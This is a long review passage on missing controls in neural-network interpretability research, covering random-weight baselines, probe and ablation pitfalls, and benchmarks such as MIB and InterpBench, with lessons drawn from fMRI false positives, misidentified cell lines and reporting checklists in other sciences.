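Abdelhalim and colleagues could easily have found the older warning. They cite Belinkov's review of probing, which discusses control tasks, but not Hewitt and Liang's paper. They had also reported the problem with shuffled features in their own 2025 paper, *Prediction is not Explanation*. They took a working procedure from the literature, with its datasets, settings and scores, along with many reports of success. They added the checks themselves, and they say the methods looked convincing until then.

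### Is rediscovery a waste?

Some safety researchers responded to the charge of reinvention by arguing that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself. This argument has some merit. Szegedy and colleagues had only judged by eye that random directions look as meaningful as neurons, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used blind annotation and counted the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues weren't trying to confirm the older finding, so it can't have shaped what they expected to see. Their work is therefore stronger confirmation than many planned replications would be, and it extended the result to a different kind of data and a different architecture.

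Researchers who rediscover a problem may also explain it more clearly than those who first found it. *Causal scrubbing* gave reasons specific to the insides of networks, such as a backup component that switches on when another is set to zero. Researchers erasing pixels from photographs had no reason to consider these. But knowing the older statistical problem evidently didn't prevent Li and Janson from improving on the earlier work. They went further than *Causal scrubbing* by separating the loss of information from the insertion of false information.

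The main problem with an unrecognised replication is that nobody compares it with the original. By 2017, *Network Dissection* had qualified Szegedy and colleagues' claim for image classifiers. Comparing the BERT finding with that result raises the question of whether language models differ from image classifiers in this respect or whether ten examples are too few to tell a neuron from a random direction. Readers who think the BERT study was the first to discover the effect have no reason to ask this question.

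## How did other sciences get warnings to spread with a method?

Researchers in brain imaging, cell biology and medicine also kept using methods after others had published warnings about them, in some cases for decades. Journals have since tried several ways of enforcing the advice, and people in those fields have counted how many papers followed it, which lets us judge each remedy by its results.

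### False positives in brain scans

A functional MRI (fMRI) scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers then test every voxel for a difference between two conditions, such as looking at faces and resting. With a threshold of p < 0.05, a voxel where nothing is happening still passes 5% of the time, so in 10,000 such voxels about 500 will look active by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in $m$ tests at threshold $\alpha$ is

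$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

Early fMRI studies commonly used a significance threshold of 0.001. With 10,000 tests, that makes at least one false positive almost certain (over 99.99%), and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that a typical experiment may involve more than 100,000. The simplest correction divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.000005, which keeps the chance of any false positive just under 5%. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels vary together, so researchers have developed corrections that account for this.

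In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. With an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels seemed to respond to the photographs. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons removed all of them. Statisticians already knew that running thousands of uncorrected tests produces false positives, but the absurd result made the problem hard to forget. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from the study.

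Surveys from the following years establish that nearly all researchers were correcting their results by 2017, but not why. Carp found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* (Guo, Parlar and colleagues, 2014) found that 81 of 100 clinical studies reported one, and another survey found that 6% of 814 studies were uncorrected. By 2017 the uncorrected share was 4.4% of 388 studies, according to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018). The three earlier surveys cover overlapping years and still differ by up to 35 points, so the choice of journals and studies matters at least as much as the date. None of the surveys gives a baseline from before the salmon study.

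Researchers who preferred not to correct for multiple comparisons could also cite Lieberman and Cunningham, who in the same year as the salmon study recommended an uncorrected threshold of 0.005 with a minimum cluster of 10 or 20 voxels. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found that 152 of 225 citing papers used it to justify their threshold. Of these, only 30 followed the recommendation exactly, 78 used a different uncorrected threshold, often a stricter one, and 44 applied a formal correction.

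### Errors in the standard software

Most fMRI studies test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead of single voxels. The researcher keeps the voxels that pass a first p-value threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and then checks whether any remaining cluster is larger than noise would produce. The result depends on the software's assumptions about noise.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested those assumptions on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses with made-up task timings, as if the people had been performing tasks. About 5% of the analyses should have found an effect by chance, but the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, gave false-positive rates as high as 70%. The test works like an untrained-network baseline, because it runs the whole analysis on data with no effect to find.

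*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, explains the cause. The packages assumed that the correlation between voxels falls quickly with distance and that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain, and neither assumption holds for real scans. The errors were severe with a first threshold of 0.01 and much smaller with 0.001. A permutation test avoids both assumptions by shuffling the data many times to see how large clusters get by chance. The team had to validate this remedy too. It worked well for comparing two groups, but it gave too many false positives in some analyses of a single group, which the team traced to artefacts such as signals from large veins.

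Flandin and Friston (2017) replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only when the first threshold is low, and that this was already well known. Specialists may well have known it, but many users evidently did not act on it. Eklund and colleagues estimate that about 2,500 of 23,000 published fMRI studies used the 0.01 setting with the faulty assumptions.

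The team had published similar results years earlier to little notice, according to Discover's blog post *Cluster Failure*. The 2016 paper appeared in a prominent journal and stated that the results called some 40,000 studies into question, roughly the number of fMRI studies in existence. That overstatement helped the warning reach a wide audience. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, saying that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, according to NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016).

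Yeung's survey found that researchers' thresholds closely followed their software. Among studies that judged clusters, 70.9% of those using SPM chose a first threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with 37.6% for AFNI and 23.1% for FSL, where the default was 0.01. An earlier survey had found about 20% for FSL, so years of recommendations had barely changed its users' choices. Laboratories that choose SPM may differ in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the default. The survey also ended in July 2017, only a year after *Cluster failure*, so many of the papers in it were probably in preparation before the warning.

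AFNI's developers added a permutation test, which all three packages then offered, and a more realistic model of the correlation between voxels. Two journals issued guidelines in 2016. One asked for a threshold such as 0.001 unless researchers used a permutation test, while the other allowed looser thresholds in studies that did not aim to locate activity precisely. But making a better test available did not ensure that researchers used it, as only 6 of the 270 cluster studies in Yeung's survey had used a permutation test.

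### Cells under the wrong name

Cell biologists grow "lines" of cells that divide indefinitely, as stand-ins for a tissue or a tumour. If a few cells of a fast-growing line get into another culture, they can replace the original cells while the label on the dish stays the same. The most common contaminant is HeLa, a line that a Baltimore laboratory established in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. In the late 1960s Stanley Gartler reported that HeLa had replaced at least 18 supposedly separate lines, and Walter Nelson-Rees later found it in more than 40 cultures. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* describes the disbelief and resentment both men met from colleagues.

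Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how much of the literature was affected. For 451 misidentified cell lines with no known genuine stock, they searched for papers that cited the article announcing the line or named the line in their title, abstract or keywords. They found 32,755 papers, with over 500,000 citations. They estimate that up to 10% of the papers are false hits, but their search also missed any paper that named its cells only in the main text. The papers found make up a little under 0.8% of all research articles on cells.

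That total doesn't measure how often researchers ignored a warning, because many of the papers came out before anyone had shown that the line they used was misidentified. The yearly number of such papers was still rising, but so was the number of papers on cells in general. Three case studies in the same article give better evidence. In 2001, researchers reported that the prostate cancer line ALVA-31 was really another prostate line, PC-3. Of 22 later papers that refer to ALVA-31, only two mention this. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 to check that the result did not depend on the type of cell, and so compared a line with itself. JCA-1, another supposed prostate line, turned out to come from a bladder tumour, and 3 of 18 later papers show awareness of it. Across the two lines, 35 of 40 papers did not acknowledge the published correction.

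One set of cell lines supposedly came from the thymus but actually came from a liver tumour, and 13 of the 15 most recent papers used the cells as thymus cells without comment. More recently, *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* found that the use of HeLa-contaminated lines as models of that cancer kept growing after the official announcement.

Laboratories can test a cell line's identity cheaply and reliably by comparing a set of short repeated DNA sequences in its cells with a public database. In 2010 the *International Journal of Cancer* began to require proof of identity for every human cell line before sending a manuscript to reviewers, and a staff member checks the documents. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 747 manuscripts submitted between 2018 and 2021, which used 4,138 cell lines. About 65% of the submissions arrived without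 valid documents. The checks identified 216 misidentified lines, or 5.2%, and the true share may be higher because a quarter of the lines never received valid documents. About 40% of the 216 were not on the public list of known cases, so checking only the list would have missed them.

The journal rejected 35 manuscripts for severe problems with their cells, including six with clearly falsified documents. Souren and colleagues followed 63 manuscripts that the journal had turned away and whose authors knew why. Other journals published 50 of them, 45 with the data from the misidentified cells still included. In five cases the authors had renamed the cells. Although the rule kept bad data out of one journal, it did little to protect the wider literature. The journal's editors had foreseen this and tried to form a consortium with other journals and funders, who declined because they thought that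 authors and reviewers were responsible.

Some evidence also suggests that the source of the cells matters. A German cell bank tested 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines that it received between 1990 and 2014. Contamination fell from 15 to 6% among lines that came from the laboratories that had established them or from certified banks, but stayed between 14 and 18% among lines that other laboratories had passed on. Souren and colleagues also cite a study in which papers that gave each cell line's unique database identifier had fewer problematic lines. An author who looks up the identifier sees a warning if the line is known to be false. Careful authors may also be more likely to use identifiers, so the warning may explain only part of the difference.

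### Reporting checklists

Medical journals have tried to improve papers by giving authors a list of what to report. CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials of treatments, dates from 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, five of them significantly. They were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately how the researchers hid the next patient's group from the people enrolling patients (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61), and 1.61 times as likely to explain the sample size (1.13 to 2.29).

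None of the evaluations assigned journals or manuscripts at random. A journal that endorses CONSORT may have stricter editors and attract more experienced authors, and either would produce the same pattern. "Endorsement" could mean anything from a compulsory form to a sentence in the instructions. Three of the reviewers also led the development of CONSORT, although they are frank about the weaknesses of the evidence. Nearly three decades after the first version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* still describes trial reporting as inadequate.

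*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the ARRIVE checklist for animal research. The journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to its usual process or to a request for a completed checklist. Authors and reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors then compared the 672 accepted papers with the ARRIVE guidelines, without knowing which group each paper belonged to. No paper in either group met every requirement, and the median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it.

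| Item reported | Usual process (%) | Checklist requested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing conditions and care | 52.1 | 74.1 |
| Whether allocation was random | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Calculation of sample size | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Excluded animals | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Blind assessment of results | 18.8 | 19.2 |

Only the first improvement was significant after correction for the number of items tested. Authors can easily add details such as the light cycle and type of food when asked. Blind assessment, which protects a study against bias, hardly changed, and authors cannot truthfully add it after the experiment.

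The trial's main measure was too demanding to reveal a moderate improvement. With 38 independent items, a paper that had a 90% chance of meeting each would meet all of them only about 2% of the time ($0.9^{38} \approx 0.018$). The increase for random allocation would be unlikely to occur by chance if it were the only comparison (p is about 0.001), but Hair and colleagues had not planned to analyse it separately. Reporting of sample size calculations roughly doubled, a larger relative change than the one associated with CONSORT, but the increase looks negligible because it started from 3.5%. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their headline findings do, and in both, most papers were still incomplete.

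*PLOS ONE* never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so nobody checked whether an item was on the page the author listed. Hair and colleagues contrast this with a checklist that *Nature* journals made compulsory at the first revision, after which reporting improved more than at comparable journals. They also cite evidence that reporting improves when someone assesses compliance during peer review. Their own result is a fair test of requesting a checklist, but it provides little evidence about one that editors enforce.

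### Which measures changed practice?

Published warnings have rarely changed what a method's users do. They worked better on the few people who maintain its tools. For example, AFNI's developers responded to *Cluster failure* within about a year. A small group of maintainers is easier to persuade than thousands of users, and when maintainers change a tool, its users get the change without having read the warning.

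There is stronger evidence that software defaults affect practice, because thresholds varied widely between packages but changed little among FSL users. That evidence is observational, however. Defaults also spread bad choices as readily as good ones, and FSL's default of 0.01 probably accounts for many of the 2,500 doubtful studies.

Of these cases, correction for multiple comparisons came closest to being a required control, since nearly all fMRI papers used it by 2017. But more than half of the cluster studies in Yeung's survey either used a first threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one. Researchers can meet a requirement to correct by using a correction that doesn't work, so the requirement has to specify which version of the control counts.

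Checklists that nobody verifies show little benefit, and this evidence is the most rigorous because manuscripts were randomly assigned to one process or the other. Results from the *International Journal of Cancer*, which enforced its rule, show that verification finds errors that authors miss or hide. They don't show that laboratories began to test their cells more often, because the journal has no comparable figures from before the rule. Eight years after it took effect, two thirds of submissions still arrived without proof of testing.

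### Limits of the comparison

A DNA profile can show in nearly every case whether a cell line came from a given donor, but probes and ablations have no such test. Two controls for probes gave opposite rankings for the same prompting method, and the right replacement value for an ablation depends on what the researcher wants to know, so a journal that required the same control in every interpretability paper would sometimes require the wrong one.

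The fields also differ in who could enforce a rule. Clinical and biomedical researchers need journals, which can reject their papers, though rejected cell line papers still found other publishers. Much research on circuits first appeared on blogs and forums, where no editor could ask for a missing baseline. Software defaults may also influence fewer circuits researchers, because anyone who writes a new probe or ablation from scratch doesn't start with a shared package's settings. In fMRI, SPM, FSL and AFNI together accounted for 91% of the studies in Yeung's survey, so three teams could change the default settings for almost the whole field.

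Neural networks are easier to work with in other respects. Eklund and colleagues note that few fMRI researchers archived their data, so nobody will know which of the doubtful findings would survive a better analysis. When a network's weights and the test inputs are public, anyone can repeat an old experiment with the missing control. Running the same analysis on random weights also requires no patients, animals or new scans, although training a large sparse autoencoder again can still be expensive.

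## How can controls be built into interpretability work?

Journals can enforce controls in only part of interpretability research, so other methods are also needed. Controls can be built into a standard statistical test, the software, the benchmarks that rank methods, or the instructions for an AI system that runs the experiments.

### Testing a result against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a test that could be used with almost any interpretability method. The paper begins with an experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive or negative, and some correlations reached p < 0.05. Although the network had learned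 nothing, a simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

The researchers deliberately left out any correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect that a standard one would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Suppose a sentence has $T$ tokens, and word $v$ occurs $n_v$ times and has the random embedding $e_v$. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the averaged embeddings computes

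$$w^\top \Big(\frac{1}{T} \sum_v n_v\, e_v\Big) = \sum_v \frac{n_v}{T}\,(w^\top e_v)$$

which is a weighted count of the words. With enough dimensions, the probe can give "terrible" a negative weight and "wonderful" a positive one even though both embeddings are random. The residual stream carries the embeddings to later layers, so a probe can work there too. It really does detect sentiment, but it gets it from the text and owes nothing to training.

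To separate such results from learned ones, the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on $B$ random networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ the score for random network $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The probability of it ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest possible p-value. With $B = 20$ random networks, that is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them does as well as the trained network, the p-value rises to about 0.095, so the result is significant at 0.05 only if the trained network beats all 20.

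The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property | Trained network | Random comparison | Layers significantly better than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | All weights random | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All weights random | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Trained embeddings, random blocks | Final layers |

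On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have reported a strong result. The test doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and averaging over tokens helps random networks by preserving information about word counts. For place names, most of what the probe found was already in Pythia's trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates. After random blocks had processed those embeddings, the figure was about 38% at the last layer. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was still highly significant because the random networks varied so little.

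The paper claims that no such artefact can remain once the comparison includes fully random weights, which is too strong. The test limits false positives but doesn't eliminate them, since up to one random network in twenty would still pass at a threshold of 0.05. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Dividing 0.05 by 12 gives a threshold of 0.0042, but the smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 0.0099, so no layer could pass. A researcher would need at least 239. It takes less computation to score each network by its best layer, which turns the twelve tests into one.

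### What to randomise

Random weights are one of several comparisons in the paper, which asks researchers to report the one they chose. Each tests something different.

| Comparison | What stays the same | The result should get worse if it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training of any kind |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | What the embeddings contain | Training of the blocks |
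| One block given new random weights | The rest of the trained network | Training of that block |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Particular neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | A real link between activations and labels |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned early | Later training |

A badly chosen comparison makes the test useless. Suppose a researcher tests a linear probe by applying a random rotation $Q$ to the activations. If the original probe had weights $w$, a probe with weights $Qw$ gives exactly the same outputs:

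$$(Qw)^\top (Qh) = w^\top h$$

A linear probe is as accurate on the rotated activations as on the originals, however much the network has learned, so no linear probe could ever pass this control. Rotation suits claims about individual neurons. On the sentiment task, the shuffled-label control is too easy to pass. Word counts predict sentiment, so even a probe on the untrained, randomly initialized BERT would beat one trained on shuffled labels.

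The paper sorts failures of interpretability into four kinds:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher reports that a probe can decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

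According to the paper, standard statistics handles estimation error, and comparisons like those in the table handle much of the mismatch. The second claim is optimistic for probes, because a probe that scores higher on the trained network than on every random network may still read something the trained network doesn't use.

### When several explanations fit

The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network. A researcher chooses which explanations to allow, how often each question $q$ comes up, and how to measure the error $D$ between the network's answer and the explanation's. The average error is

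$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D\big(\text{answer}_{\text{network}}(q),\ \text{answer}_e(q)\big)\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences between explanations that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Existing measures fit this scheme. In a standard circuit test, for example, the allowed explanations are subnetworks, and the question is what the model outputs when researchers ablate everything outside the subnetwork.

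A small example from the paper shows how such a test can fail to single out one explanation. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the output exactly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only $\{A, B\}$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$.

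Further interventions can rule out the wrong circuits. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ does not include $A$ and predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A, B\}$ remains. Wang and colleagues' completeness test for the two-name circuit works similarly, by removing components from both the circuit and the model. When at least one explanation predicts every result correctly, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

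The paper recommends richer interventions when redundant pathways cause the ambiguity, and a narrower class of explanations when the method is too flexible, as with a powerful probe. If several candidate explanations remain, researchers should report them all. They should also state how badly the best explanation fits and how much the result varies between seeds and datasets. Researchers can use the paper's notation for planning without printing it, but the paper does require them to report comparisons, uncertainty and scope.

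It also answers five rival views:

- Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without statistics. The paper replies that many recent improvements, such as limits on probe complexity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that people introduced one at a time.
- Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm. They still need evidence that singles it out.
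- Others would choose the simplest explanation, which doesn't help in the example with $A$ and $B$.
- Bordt and colleagues would treat explanations as descriptive statistics. The paper accepts this for observations but objects that claims about what a component does require interventions.
- Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness. The paper warns that a test of usefulness without a random comparison can still produce dead salmons.

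The reply to the pragmatists is the weakest. If a probe for sentiment on a random network correctly classifies new reviews, its user has what they wanted. Comparing against a random network would show only that they didn't need a trained one.

The paper exempts exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems with no fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploratory work is reasonable, but later researchers may cite an exploratory finding as if someone had tested it. Many controls take too little compute to justify skipping them. For example, rotating activations or giving one block new weights takes at most one forward pass and no retraining.

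### Checks inside software

Grant and colleagues suggested that software could check automatically whether an intervention produces unnatural activations. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, put a version of this into a library for analysing the reward models that score a language model's answers. The library fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to natural activations, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation $a$:

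$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

By default, it flags any activation with $D$ above 2. In one dimension, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean, and about 5% of ordinary Gaussian values exceed 2. But squared distances add up across dimensions, so the average $D^2$ of ordinary activations equals the number of dimensions $d$, and a typical activation lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. The two reward models that Nadaf analysed have 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary activation is about 64 from the mean. With Gaussian activations, a threshold of 2 would flag 95% of them in ten dimensions and practically all of them in 4,096. Flagging only 5% would require a threshold of about 65.

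Nadaf describes no scaling for dimension. If the code follows the published formula, the check flags nearly every patch. The library then calls a flagged patch "harmless" if it changes the reward by less than a tenth of the original difference between the two answers, and "pernicious" otherwise. When every patch is flagged, that label depends only on the size of the effect, so any component that matters would look like the source of an artefact.

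The check is also optional, because it belongs to a separate class that users have to call. The paper's example code uses the ordinary patching tool, so a user who copies it gets no warning. The library's test for biases in reward models is also risky by default, because it comes with only one to three pairs of answers per bias. For repetition, it reports an infinite effect size from a single pair. Nadaf calls the infinite value an artefact and recommends at least 30 pairs.

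More usefully, the library returns results from attribution, which adds up each component's direct contribution to the reward, in the same format as results from patching, so one line of code compares them. Nadaf compared them for one pair of answers in each of three categories, and the two rankings of components had an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one case, the last feedforward block had the largest direct contribution, but the first block had by far the largest patching effect. Some disagreement was inevitable, because patching the first block also changes everything the later blocks compute. But anyone who makes the comparison will see that a direct contribution is a poor guide to a component's total effect, even if they don't know the literature.

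### Benchmarks and known circuits

A benchmark can fix choices that researchers would otherwise make themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two parts. One tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding the part of an activation that carries a given variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The tasks are completing sentences that contain two names, arithmetic, simple questions about the colours of objects, and school science. Every prompt comes with fixed altered versions that supply the replacement activations, so researchers can't choose the ablation that makes their circuit score best. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

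For circuits, MIB starts from the difference $m$ between the logits of two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 and the full network reaches 2 because one component adds 3 and another subtracts 1. A circuit with only the first component has a faithfulness of 1.5. Researchers who want the parts that help performance would count this as a success, while those who want to reproduce the whole algorithm would count it as an error of 0.5. Earlier work often mixed the two aims, so Mueller and colleagues use two scores:

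$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when allowed to keep a fraction $k$ of the connections. Averaging over sizes stops a method from scoring best through a lucky choice of size. It also gives little weight to small circuits, because those with up to a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of the range of $k$. This affects CPR more than CMD, since large circuits usually behave much like the full network and add little to CMD.

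On MIB, methods that estimate effects from gradients or learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. At finding variables, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The comparison with neurons is a valuable control because, without it, good autoencoder scores would have suggested that the features had helped. The success of distributed alignment search calls for more caution, because the method optimises what MIB scores, and a direction that works through a dormant pathway could therefore score well.

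These scores measure behaviour under intervention, which may not show whether a method has found the right mechanism. Researchers can check that directly on a network they have trained to implement a specified circuit. InterpBench is a collection of such networks, and MIB includes one made in a similar way for the two-name task.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness scores on ten InterpBench models and four published circuits in ordinary language models. They made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some components for others. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model (or, for one task, the correct answer). Both measurements used resampling outside the circuit. They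 call a pair of circuits misranked if the one scored as more faithful does worse on the second measure. The shares below are calculated from their counts for pairs of altered circuits.

| Models | Ablation used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked (%) | Misranked, with a loss of at least 5 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language models | Resampling | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary language models | Mean | 15.5 | 5.9 |
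| Ordinary language models | Zero | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| InterpBench | Resampling | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| InterpBench | Mean | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| InterpBench | Zero | 33.2 | 23.2 |

With resampling, most misrankings were by small margins. The median loss in the ordinary language models was one percentage point, about as much as chance differences between two sets of 100 prompts could produce. Zero ablation did far worse, but the comparison is biased against it because the second measure uses resampling. Miller and colleagues had already argued that the replacement value partly defines the task, and a score for one task needn't predict performance on another.

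Misranking was more common among circuits that automatic methods found in the ordinary language models. With resampling, choosing between two circuits from the same method by faithfulness gave the worse one in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, with average losses of one to two points. These circuits were often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

On InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known, faithfulness measured with resampling scored an altered circuit above the known one in at most 9.3% of comparisons for any model. In those cases, the altered circuit's agreement with the model was lower than the known circuit's by an average of under half a percentage point. With zero ablation, faithfulness scored the altered circuit higher in 72% of comparisons for one model, and those altered circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the known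 circuit did.

A high score still doesn't identify the mechanism. In nearly all the InterpBench models, one automatic method, EAP-IG, produced 30 different circuits of the same size as the known one. On average, they agreed with the full model 99.7 to 100% of the time, and in every model this was at least as often as the known circuit did. At most one of the 30 can be the known circuit. All 30 may contain the connections that matter, because Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the known circuit, including any that do nothing. But a researcher who had only the scores couldn't tell which connections matter.

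Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the altered signals a circuit receives when everything outside it is ablated. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values, leaving the circuits unchanged. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, which made chance reversals more likely, but each reversal also had to hold on prompts not used in the search.

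### Surveys and system cards

A survey can put caveats in the chapter that teaches the method. Barez and colleagues do this for probes in their 2026 survey. Their section on control tasks comes right after the section on training a probe, and is followed by sections on probe complexity, amnesic probing and appropriate uses. Their chapter on sparse autoencoders also has a section on failure modes, including features that change with the random seed. The survey comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings. Many people learn a method by copying working code, so a control in a notebook could reach readers who skip the chapter.

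Controls are needed more in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis when the weights are private. A probe's accuracy means more if the developer also gives the accuracy on an untrained copy of the network. In steering, a developer adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The obvious control is to add random directions of the same length, but it is fairly easy to pass because in thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction the network uses. A direction computed from the same activations with shuffled labels is a harder test because it tends to lie where the activations vary most.

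### AI agents that run the experiments

Researchers have begun to hand interpretability experiments to AI agents, which could apply known controls at scale but could also repeat known mistakes. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent wrote its own test prompts and had tools to patch activations, view attention weights and translate intermediate activations into predicted words. It used these tools about 14 times per component. The researchers then used another language model, GPT-5, to assess whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

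The agent's results looked competitive with those of human experts, but so did those of a simpler system in which the same language model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in one pass. The agent's extra experiments therefore did not consistently improve its results on this measure.

The published circuits were also a poor standard for checking answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the two-name circuit, it listed the attention heads and their functions from memory, without any experiments. GPT-5 showed signs of having memorized the circuit too. Some of the published answers are also doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

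To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, they mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

If Claude had ignored the evidence, its accuracy would not have changed with $\alpha$. Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so memory can't explain the whole performance. The small effect of weaker noise is harder to interpret. Suppose an experiment gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and shuffling moves that probability to an unrelated word. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the unrelated word gets 0.48 from the shuffled results and "Mary" keeps 0.32 from the original ones. A system could still answer correctly, either by picking the sensible word from this evidence or by already knowing the answer.

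Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used the size of the change as the distance between two heads, and checked whether heads that the agent had grouped together were closer to each other than to the rest. Scores run from −1 to 1. For the two-name task in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03 on average and the experts' groups 0.21. Without the random groups as a control, a score near zero would look like failure. Self-repair is a weakness of this measure, because if the model can make up for the loss of either head, swapping their weights may change little even though they do different jobs.

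It is still unknown whether agents apply known controls without being told to, and this study did not test it. The agent varied its prompts to see whether an explanation held more widely, for instance by replacing the two people in a sentence with companies, but it had no tool for repeating an analysis on an untrained network. A direct test would be to give an agent that tool and a network with random weights, without telling it that the weights are random, and see whether it reports a mechanism.
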